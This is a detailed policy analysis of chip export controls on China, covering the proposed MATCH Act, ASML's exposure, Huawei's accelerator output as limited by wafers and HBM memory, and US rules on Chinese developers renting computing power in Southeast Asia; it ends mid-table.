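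The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said that China can't make its own chips without these tools and probably won't be able to for years (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). Supporters now want to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. On 25 November the office of Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, said it expected this to happen (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). In early December Congress had still not decided. According to *ASML Aktie* (2026), a German note for investors, a vote was expected around the middle of the month.

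The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill since at least June, when the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, met the US commerce secretary and members of Congress. Sjoerdsma accepts that sensitive technology could end up where it harms Dutch security, but he told Bloomberg that any restrictions must be voluntary (The Straits Times, *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*). A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners" (reprinted in Freedom Bunker, *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant*, 2026). Germany and the European Commission also object, and on 3 December Dutch members of parliament urged Congress to reject the bill. European politicians also complain of a double standard, because Washington still lets American companies sell some AI chips to China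 while it tries to stop European machine sales.

The prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Sjoerdsma says that if it passes anyway, his government will ask the administration not to enforce it. The Senate text might leave some room for that, because the controls would apply to an ally's companies only after American officials certified that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would materially undermine national security. Under the House text, the controls would apply unless officials certified that every allied supplier had adopted equivalent rules.

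Japan faces the same deadlines, but its position is less clear. Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does, which gives the Japanese government a strong commercial reason to resist. But Japan also relies on the United States for its defence, so it has a reason to avoid a public fight. If only one of Japan and the Netherlands adopted the American rules, the United States would apply its own controls to the other's exports, so neither government can protect its companies simply by holding out.

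On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that he was working to make sure the bill didn't pass. *Dutch FM concludes China visit amid efforts to adjust China ties* (2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times, presented the visit as a sign that the new Dutch government wants to repair relations after disputes over chips. Both countries' ministers called for more dialogue. The EU had already agreed in October to strengthen its dialogue with China on export controls and to work on advance warnings when either side adds companies to its control lists, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-China trade talks grapple with tariffs, rare earths, and export controls* (2026). Such talks can make licensing more predictable for ASML, but they also give Beijing a regular opportunity to ask for looser controls.

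### The cost to ASML

China's share of ASML's business has changed sharply from year to year. Chinese companies accounted for about 15 percent of its equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024, when they were buying heavily. China's share of total revenue was 29.1 percent in 2025, and ASML expects about 20 percent in 2026. (IO+ gives 33 percent for 2025, perhaps because it used machine sales instead of total revenue.)

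ASML expects revenue of €44–45 billion in 2026, about €9 billion of it from China, according to *ASML Aktie*, another German investors' note. The bill wouldn't end all of ASML's Chinese business, since the company could still sell some older machines and supply existing foreign-owned factories. According to IO+, finance chief Roger Dassen estimates that revenue could fall by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent. Based on expected 2026 revenue, ASML could lose €6.2–6.8 billion in sales a year.

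IO+ describes Dassen's figure as the effect of a full servicing ban, which is probably wrong. Services make up about a quarter of ASML's revenue worldwide. If the proportion is the same in China, servicing there brings in only about 5 percent of the company's total revenue. The figure makes more sense as an estimate of lost machine sales and servicing combined. Analysts at JPMorgan expect a somewhat smaller loss, with ASML's 2028 revenue about 10 percent below earlier forecasts if the bill takes effect, according to *1/3 unter dem Rekord* (2026).

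ASML is well placed to absorb a loss of this size. Its revenue in 2025 was €32.7 billion, and its 2026 revenue would be higher than that even after a 15 percent loss. It also expects demand in 2027 and 2028 to exceed what it can build, so other customers might buy some of the machines meant for China. The benefit would be limited because demand is strongest for EUV machines and China buys DUV machines. Sales to other customers also could not replace the income from servicing machines in Chinese factories.

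### Would a ban speed up Chinese substitutes?

Supporters of tighter controls can point out that SMIC is using DUV machines, which Chinese companies were still allowed to buy, to make AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950. Five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers raised their equipment sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024, according to a congressional investigation cited in the Amuse on X essay. The controls introduced during those years evidently still allowed a large trade. Supporters also argue on commercial grounds that American toolmakers lose sales to rivals in allied countries with weaker rules.

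Dassen argues that cutting off sales would push China to develop competing machines faster. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound, if incomplete. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its production on an inferior local machine. If it can't, the local toolmaker gains a guaranteed customer and the practical experience it needs to improve. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026.

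That rise doesn't show what a total ban would add. It happened while Beijing was promoting local suppliers anyway and ASML was selling China large numbers of DUV machines. The figure also covers all kinds of chipmaking tools, and lithography is among the hardest to copy. At most, Dassen's argument shows that a ban means fewer machines for China now but stronger Chinese competitors later. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long the ban delays China and how much a government values the delay.

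Critics also warn that lost Chinese sales would shrink the research budgets that keep foreign toolmakers ahead. This argument is weak in ASML's case while its revenue is growing fast, but it may be stronger in Tokyo Electron's.

Chinese toolmakers also depend on foreign parts. The House text lists light sources, optics and lasers among the components officials should consider controlling, and the Senate bill would cut Chinese toolmakers off from nearly all parts containing American or allied technology. The Netherlands and Japan could restrict those parts under their own laws while still licensing finished machines for factories that make ordinary chips. This would slow the development of Chinese substitutes for foreign machines without giving Chinese chipmakers a new reason to buy them, and it would cost ASML much less than a ban on immersion machines.

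## How far equipment and memory controls cut Chinese AI chip supply

Restrictions on machines and parts affect AI developers only if Chinese companies end up with fewer or weaker accelerators. The effect can be measured at four stages: the equipment China imports, the advanced wafers its factories process, the working chips on those wafers, and the accelerators completed by adding memory to those chips. China's equipment imports kept rising for more than a year after the first Japanese and Dutch controls on DUV-era equipment. But China still makes few accelerators, and by 2026 the main reason was probably a shortage of memory.

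### Imports rose before the deadlines

Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the first Dutch controls on DUV machines in September, though ASML could keep shipping under existing licences until the end of the year. Chinese chipmakers stocked up, importing $2.58 billion of Dutch lithography machines in the first seven months of 2023, 65 percent more than a year earlier. Shen (2023) notes that this already exceeded ASML's forecast for its Chinese sales for the whole year. In November China imported another 16 Dutch systems for $763 million, more than eleven times the value a year earlier, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's imports of Dutch chip-making equipment surged tenfold in November*.

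The customs figures below, for machines that make integrated circuits, come from Hsiao, in *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands*.

| Shipped from | 2022 | 2023 | Average price per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | $2.56bn | $7.24bn | $13.8m, then $29.7m |
| Japan | $5.89bn | $7.52bn | $1.1m, then $1.5m |
| United States | $2.97bn | $2.85bn | $1.2m, then $1.5m |

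The average price of a Dutch machine doubled because China was buying more of the advanced DUV models. Imports from Japan grew fastest in July, the month of the Japanese deadline, and in December.

Stockpiling wasn't the only cause. Bermingham's *Dutch exports to China tumble* (2025) reports that ASML's chief executive blamed a backlog from 2022, when the company couldn't build enough machines to meet demand. TechNode's *China's imports of chip-making equipment rose by 93% in Q3* (2023) puts the usual wait for a machine at six months to a year, so ASML must have taken many of these orders before the Dutch rule took effect. A backlog can explain why China received so many machines in those two years, but the deadline better explains the jump in the last weeks before the licences ran out.

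Imports fell after the deadline but stayed high. In January and February 2024, China received 32 Dutch lithography systems worth $1.06 billion. TrendForce's *China Imports 32 Lithography Systems in 2 Months* (2024) calculates that this was 45 percent less than in the preceding period and more than three times as much as a year earlier.

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, published by the US House Select Committee on the CCP in October 2025, shows that Chinese orders for ASML's newly restricted NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero in 2024, while orders for the slightly older 1980i nearly tripled. China's share of all the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024. The 1980i can also make 7-nanometre chips, though less efficiently. Chinese factories had already ordered large numbers of them by September 2024, when the Dutch government began requiring licences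 for the machine everywhere in China. The committee was arguing for tighter controls, but it took these figures from the records of the five largest toolmakers.

Japanese toolmakers' sales to China dropped in 2025 and 2026. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales fell from half in the second quarter of 2024 to 27 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Five leading Japanese toolmakers together sold 12 percent less to China in the financial year to March 2026, the first fall on record, according to 华侨网's *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%* (2026), which relays a Nikkei Asia analysis. The controls may have contributed, but total spending on chip equipment in China stayed flat in 2025, at about $49 billion, and Chinese toolmakers had taken over much of the business.

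China's imports of chipmaking machines in 2023 totaled $27.4 billion on Hsiao's definition, but Quartz (2024) reported nearly $40 billion on a broader one. Customs figures also classify imports by where the shipment began. Direct imports from the United States fell to about $2 billion in 2025, yet three American toolmakers reported $19 billion of Chinese revenue in their 2025 financial years. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* attributes much of the gap to the toolmakers' factories in Singapore and Malaysia, which together shipped $9.1 billion of equipment to China.

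### Advanced wafers and working chips

SMIC doesn't publish its advanced capacity or yields, so all figures are outside estimates. The research firm SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calls these numbers conservative, and they exclude the factories Huawei is building for itself. If they are roughly right, the equipment controls have not stopped SMIC from expanding by a third each year, partly with machines it bought before the rules tightened.

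Many of the chips on those wafers don't work. Defects fall more or less at random, so a large die (one piece of silicon cut from the wafer) is more likely to contain one. In a simple model, the share of working dies is *e*<sup>−DA</sup>, where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI's report on Huawei's chips gives an example in which 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same rate, 35 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, and 18 percent of 665-square-millimetre dies.

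Huawei's main accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. The newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400 each. A standard wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies, of which 14 would work, or 143 of the smaller ones, of which 50 would work. Shrinking the die therefore roughly doubles the area of working silicon from each wafer. The smaller die's 35 percent yield is close to the 40 percent that industry insiders give for advanced Chinese chips, but it depends on an assumed yield for a phone chip.

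### From wafers to accelerators

SemiAnalysis's baseline scenario gives Huawei's Ascend dies at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month. A year of production at that rate would go as follows:

1. SMIC processes 240,000 wafers.
2. At 143 dies per wafer, it prints 34.3 million dies.
3. At a yield of 35 percent, 12 million of them work.
4. Each accelerator takes two dies, which makes 6 million pairs.
5. If 80 percent survive packaging, the step that joins the dies and memory into one device, Huawei has 4.8 million accelerators.

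That is about three times the highest estimate of what Huawei will make in 2026. Some of the difference comes from production time. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to finished processor, compared with three months for similar chips at Taiwan's TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. So about two-thirds of the wafers SMIC starts in 2026 will not become accelerators until 2027. Huawei may also get fewer than 20,000 wafers, because SMIC makes phone processors and supplies other AI chip designers. One of them, Cambricon, is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Even with enough dies, Huawei would also need memory for them.

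### Why memory is probably the tighter limit

Three companies make nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix and Samsung in Korea, and Micron in the United States. In December 2024 the United States began requiring a licence for sales of HBM to China. The foreign direct product rule extends this requirement to memory that Samsung and SK Hynix make in Korea, without the need for a Korean law. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that the restriction still applied to all three makers in November 2026.

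Chinese companies had again bought ahead of the deadline. Epoch AI estimates that they accumulated about 13 million 16-gigabyte memory stacks. SemiAnalysis, as reported by Wccftech, counts 11.4 million from Samsung alone. Epoch's model gives Huawei 80 percent of the stock, or 10.4 million stacks, of which it would have used about 7.6 million by the end of 2025. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks. If a fifth are lost in packaging, as the model assumes, the remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more accelerators. The model projects that Huawei will make these in 2026.

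After that, Huawei depends on smuggling and Chinese suppliers, mainly CXMT. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. New capacity takes months to produce finished chips, and early yields are low. Epoch AI calculates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, will supply enough HBM for about 240,000 accelerators in 2026.

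Even that may be too high. In late November, Downing found that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. CXMT had reportedly begun risk production (early runs before a process is fully proven) of HBM3E, the generation used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Huawei was shipping HBM that it describes as its own, but had not named the manufacturer.

Huawei has partly designed around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its Ascend 950PR probably uses a slower memory similar to the kind in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei recommends it for processing users' prompts, which needs less bandwidth than generating the answers. It keeps its HBM for the 950DT.

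The next table shows Epoch AI's estimate of how many accelerators each source of memory can equip in 2026.

| Memory | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM that Huawei acquired before 2026 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 |

The smuggling estimate is the weakest part, because Epoch infers it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls it highly speculative. The estimate also affects the second row, because HBM smuggled in 2025 would have left more of the old stock for 2026.

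Applying these limits to the wafer calculation shows how much the yield matters:

| Share of dies that work | Accelerators from 20,000 wafers a month | After the limit on all memory | With Chinese memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7m | 0.7m | 0.7m |
| 10% | 1.4m | 1.4m | 1.0m |
| 20% | 2.7m | 1.5m | 1.0m |
| 35% | 4.8m | 1.5m | 1.0m |
| 60% | 8.2m | 1.5m | 1.0m |

Above a yield of about 11 percent, better manufacturing at SMIC would add no accelerators in this example, because there would be no memory for them. The result depends on the supply of wafers, however. If Huawei got only 5,000 a month, a yield of 35 percent would produce 1.2 million accelerators, and yield would be the limit again. At that yield, memory becomes the tighter constraint once Huawei gets more than about 6,200 wafers a month, a tenth of SMIC's estimated capacity. (The example treats every accelerator as a 950,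 although the 910Cs need larger dies and Huawei had a stock of those from TSMC.)

Many of the published figures on this shortage trace back to SemiAnalysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Huawei's decision to build half of its 2026 output around slower memory is better evidence, since the company would have had little reason to do so if it could get enough HBM. Price increases are also consistent with a shortage. Chinese companies raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50 percent as memory became more expensive, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (2026).

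### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Estimates of Huawei's production in 2026 range from 300,000 to 1.5 million accelerators.

| Estimate | Method | Ascend output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Adds up the chips that each source of memory can equip | 1.5m |
| Wall Street Journal, as Epoch reports | Huawei's own expectation | 1.5m |
| Bloomberg, 2025 | People familiar with Huawei's plans, counting dies in stock | up to 1.6m dies, or about 0.8m accelerators |
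| Analysis cited by the House committee, 2025 | Assumes that HBM remains the bottleneck | about 0.3m |

The Bloomberg figure, carried in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, is easy to misread because it counts dies, and each accelerator needs two. The lowest figure is closer to Epoch's than it seems, because Epoch's total would be 320,000 without the chips that use slower memory or old stocks of HBM.

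The estimates for 2025 also differ in what they count. The US government said Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips domestically. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, but its figure included chips built on 2.9 million dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC despite the export controls, as The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* explains.

Chip counts also greatly understate Nvidia's lead over Huawei. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, about four times Huawei's 1.5 million. To compare computing power, Epoch converts each chip into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, based on calculations per second. An Ascend 950 equals about half an H100. Huawei's expected output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, or at most 6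 percent using the ends of Epoch's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei.

Epoch assumes elsewhere in its model that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of the computing power that Chinese designers produce. If so, all Chinese designers together would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of Nvidia's output. These figures cover only Chinese-designed chips, not the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers own or rent.

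The comparison uses the chips' maximum speeds. The gap in practice is probably wider, because Nvidia's software is more mature and makes better use of its chips. But the 950DT roughly matches the H100 in memory bandwidth, which matters more than calculation speed for some tasks.

The memory shortage should ease. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. But Nvidia's output could approach 100 million H100-equivalents by then, and the weaker performance of each Ascend chip would increasingly contribute to Huawei's shortfall.

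### Which government's rules had the effect

No published estimate divides the shortfall among the governments involved, and their rules overlap. Some of it can still be traced.

The Dutch refusal to license EUV machines has limited the performance of each Chinese chip. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, fits 224 million. Density explains much less of the lead held by Nvidia's previous generation. On paper, that generation's B300 does 6.75 times as many calculations per second as Huawei's Ascend 950, but TSMC makes the B300 on an older, less dense process, so most of the gap comes from larger dies, higher power and better design. The Dutch refusal may still account for some of the gap, because low yields without EUV probably pushed Huawei towards smaller dies. The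 later Dutch rules on DUV machines have had no comparable effect that outsiders can see, since SMIC's capacity is still growing.

The effect of Japan's controls is the hardest to detect. Chinese imports of Japanese chip equipment rose by 28 percent in the year the controls began. In the first half of 2025 they were only 2.9 percent lower than a year earlier, according to TrendForce's *China's 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025). Japanese licensing may have kept some machines out of some factories, but import totals can't show that. In 2024 Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion of equipment to Chinese companies already on American restriction lists, and ASML sold them $2.98 billion. The House Select Committee on the CCP puts the combined figure for the three big American toolmakers at $786 million.

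The limit on HBM comes from an American rule that works mainly through Korean companies. In the wafer example, Huawei could have finished 4.8 million accelerators with unlimited HBM, equivalent to about 2.4 million H100s, or 10 percent of Nvidia's output instead of 4 percent. This is a rough upper bound on the rule's effect. The true effect is probably smaller because HBM is scarce everywhere, and Huawei would have had to outbid other buyers, including Nvidia, which takes about half of the world's supply. The Korean government could mainly influence enforcement, for example by investigating distributors that resell Korean memory to China.

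Middle powers have also left some equipment for stacking chips largely uncontrolled. HBM makers grind memory wafers down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, hold them on temporary carriers, cut them up and stack the pieces. Japan's DISCO makes grinding and cutting machines, and Austria's EV Group and Germany's SUSS MicroTec make equipment for temporary bonding. Epoch AI lists these tools as facing few export controls or none. The same is true of machines from the Dutch company Besi that bond finished dies directly together, a technique Huawei wants for future processors. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Controls on this equipment could slow the growth of Chinese HBM production. However, they would also affect ordinary packaging, which is a large industry in China, and Chinese companies already offer some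 substitutes.

### Chinese substitutes for foreign equipment

Chinese-made tools accounted for about 35 percent of those installed in Chinese chip factories in 2025, up from 25 percent a year earlier (Wang, 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). By value, their share of new purchases was only about 23 percent (이, 2026, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*). The difference suggests that factories buy their cheaper machines locally and their most expensive ones abroad.

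Progress varies by type of machine. The Chinese share by value rose from 10 percent in 2021 to 37 percent in 2025 for etching machines, and from 23 to 30 percent for cleaning machines. It remains below 25 percent for measurement and for ion implantation, which adds impurities to silicon to control how it conducts, according to a 凤凰网 report.

Lithography is much further behind. Shanghai Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei, has reportedly built a prototype DUV machine that SMIC is testing. The House Select Committee on the CCP reported in October 2025 that no Chinese company had a commercially viable DUV machine, although a 2015 Chinese government plan had set 2025 as the target for an immersion model.

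Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had also built a prototype EUV machine, which could generate EUV light but had not produced working chips. A production machine also needs extremely accurate mirrors, a light source that runs reliably for months, and enough speed to pay for itself. The optics may be the hardest part to replace. ASML buys its optics from one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, and told investors that it would effectively be unable to do business if that supply ended. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

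Huawei's alternative is to stack two layers of processor circuits, which increases density without finer printing. It is starting with phone chips and plans the first stacked Ascend chip for 2030. Stacking larger chips is difficult because both layers have to work. If 70 percent of small phone dies work, about half of the two-layer stacks will too. Epoch estimates that with 800-square-millimetre dies and the same defect density, only about 1 percent of stacks would work.

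Chinese HBM is the substitute that could raise accelerator output soonest. State media report rapid progress in China's chip industry. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that CXMT has begun mass production of its fifth generation of ordinary memory, and that Huawei now expects its Ascend 960DT in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. Neither announcement shows that CXMT can make HBM in volume. A teardown of the Ascend 950DT could help show who made its memory. Analysts who took apart the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

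## Controlling computing power rented to Chinese developers abroad

Chinese developers can get around the shortage of accelerators at home by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. The chips stay in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, while the developer's engineers use them over the internet from China. Controls on shipping chips to China didn't clearly apply to this arrangement. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand could have restricted it under their own laws, but the data centres brought a lot of investment. In November 2026 the United States imposed its own restrictions.

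### Why developers rent in Southeast Asia

Data centres in Southeast Asia could still buy the advanced accelerators that American rules kept out of China. The attractions of the Malaysian state of Johor include cheap electricity and submarine cables, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which relays a Deutsche Welle report. Alibaba's cloud business has three data centres in Johor and three around Kuala Lumpur, and ByteDance also uses capacity in Johor.

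The main estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which forecast in October that capacity rented abroad would make up 24 percent of China's total computing power by the end of 2026 and 31 percent a year later. About three-quarters of this capacity is in Southeast Asia, which would put the region's share at 18 percent of China's total at the end of 2026. Rented chips may matter more for training frontier models than their share of the total suggests, because they include Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which Chinese companies can't legally import.

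There is much less evidence about which models developers trained this way. The strongest case is Moonshot, which reportedly prefers overseas providers when it rents chips for training. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* mentions a post on X in which former OpenAI researcher Will DePue claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. The claim is unverified, and even if it is true, some of those chips could have been smuggled into China instead of rented.

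### How a rental contract works

A rental through an intermediary can involve four companies:

1. A cloud company based outside China buys servers that contain Nvidia chips.
2. It leases space and power for them in a data centre that belongs to a second company.
3. A foreign subsidiary of the Chinese customer pays for the computing power, sometimes far in advance.
4. The cloud company runs the servers and gives the Chinese parent company remote access.

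Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid about $4.2 billion in advance to the cloud company Megaspeed and others for capacity in Southeast Asia, and took some of their assets as security. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* attributes this to a person familiar with the deal, who said such prepayments are common. At least one of the sites was apparently in Johor. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre there owned by the Malaysian group YTL.

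The owner of a data center building may not know who uses the chips inside. An analyst at MBSB Research made this point in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), adding that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. A government that wants to know who is training models in its territory would have to question the cloud company as well as the building's owner.

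Most people in the industry thought these rentals were lawful. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, prohibited shipments of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review (2026) explains that the rule left open whether the prohibition covered renting a Chinese company access to the chips. In 2025 BIS also abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that would have limited some of these services.

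BIS now claims that the 2023 rule already covered data centres whose main users were Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements "contestable". Nvidia told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49 percent of new business, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). That is just under the 50 percent limit in BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, so Nvidia may have seen some risk earlier, though it may have had other reasons for its cap.

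### What a host government can do

A host government controls the ports, the power grid and the companies that run the data centres.

| Measure | What it can stop or detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Import and re-export permits | Chips that leave the country without permission | Chips that stay and serve foreign customers |
| Disclosure of chips and power use | Imported chips that nobody has switched on | The identity of the users, unless operators must report it |
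| Customer checks | Chinese ownership behind a foreign company | Owners hidden behind several layers of resale |
| Limits on land and electricity | Growth of the whole industry | Any difference between Chinese and other customers |

In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance American AI chips. This is a measure against smuggling, and it hardly affects a Chinese developer that rents chips in Johor, because those chips don't need to leave.

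The permit rule's effect on smuggling is also uncertain. In November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later shipped them out again. He didn't give dates, so this may have happened before the rule. But Malaysia's Digital Ministry was still studying whether existing laws could be used against such shipments, which suggests the government wasn't sure how much the permit rule covered.

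On 12 November Johari announced that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of accelerators they import. He also wants to know which operators and large cloud companies are behind each site. The government expects to put a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). In late November the ministry still had no details from operators about their Chinese customers, the information most important to the plan.

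Electricity figures are a poor substitute for that information. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that chips rarely draw their rated power and that other equipment on site uses electricity too. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 758 of them, the number at which the new American rule applies, draw about half a megawatt. That is half a percent of a 100-megawatt data centre's capacity, too little to pick out on a meter. The figures could reveal cruder fraud. If an importer declared 10,000 H100s and its site drew almost no power, inspectors would have good reason to visit.

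Malaysia also plans to make data centres pay for all the power they reserve, even if they don't use it. This should free up electricity and make it more expensive to keep an empty data hall as cover for smuggling, but a data centre that uses all its reserved power to serve Chinese customers would pay nothing extra.

Singapore relies on its ordinary criminal law, under which it can prosecute a company that lies to a supplier or to customs. It does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to HeadTopics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*. Singapore's police have been investigating Megaspeed since October 2025 for suspected breaches of domestic law. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reports a larger investigation into possible false declarations by buyers of servers. Both investigations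 were still open in November 2026. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that American agencies had done little to help despite repeated requests.

The November scandal over Megaspeed put more pressure on investigators in Malaysia and Singapore. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held the usual eight accelerators, the shipment contained more than 7,300 accelerators. Such cases can deter people from lying about where servers are going, but a cloud company commits no fraud if it is truthful about where its servers are going and rents them to Alibaba.

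### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, based in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres across Southeast Asia. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 over signs that chips might be going to China, according to an official statement reported in Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That month American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but has disclosed no charges.

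On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. They now need a licence for any item under American export controls, and BIS will normally refuse it. In the listing notice, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the department cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't claim that any took place.

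Alibaba says Apex has never diverted controlled chips and that it will challenge the listing. Megaspeed says it takes export controls seriously. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the firm finds every chip where it should be, that would answer the suspicion of smuggling, but it would not settle whether Megaspeed broke the 2023 rule by renting the chips to Chinese companies.

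The blacklisting quickly changed Malaysia's position. On 12 November Johari said there were no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. By 24 November government agencies were checking the company, and Malaysia's investment authority was preparing to advise all data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies.

### The American rule of 19 November 2026

BIS (2026) announced the new rule but said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which is unusual for an export control. The rule has three main parts.

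The first part controls data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The requirement still applies after delivery, so an operator that later gives Chinese companies access above that threshold also needs a licence. Suppliers are expected to obtain records of the data centre's customer checks, including whether any customer has Chinese owners. If the data centre refuses to answer, the supplier is presumed to know that the use is prohibited unless it can resolve the doubt.

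A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that a licence is also required when the direct customer is a company outside China that trains or supplies models for a Chinese user. Online shops and social networks can still rent chips for systems that only recommend products or posts. This exemption excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software, so it doesn't cover language models.

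The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. Amazon would still need permission under the first part to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese developer.

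The third part gives operators 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. Otherwise they may be unable to obtain more American chips. The rule doesn't define "significant volume", though A&O Shearman suggests using the same 12 million threshold. BIS could also accuse an operator that ignores the deadline of breaking the 2023 rule, even if the operator needs no new chips.

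### What the threshold allows

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A data centre therefore exceeds the threshold of 12 million TPP once it has 758 H100s (12 million ÷ 15,832 = 757.96).

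| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
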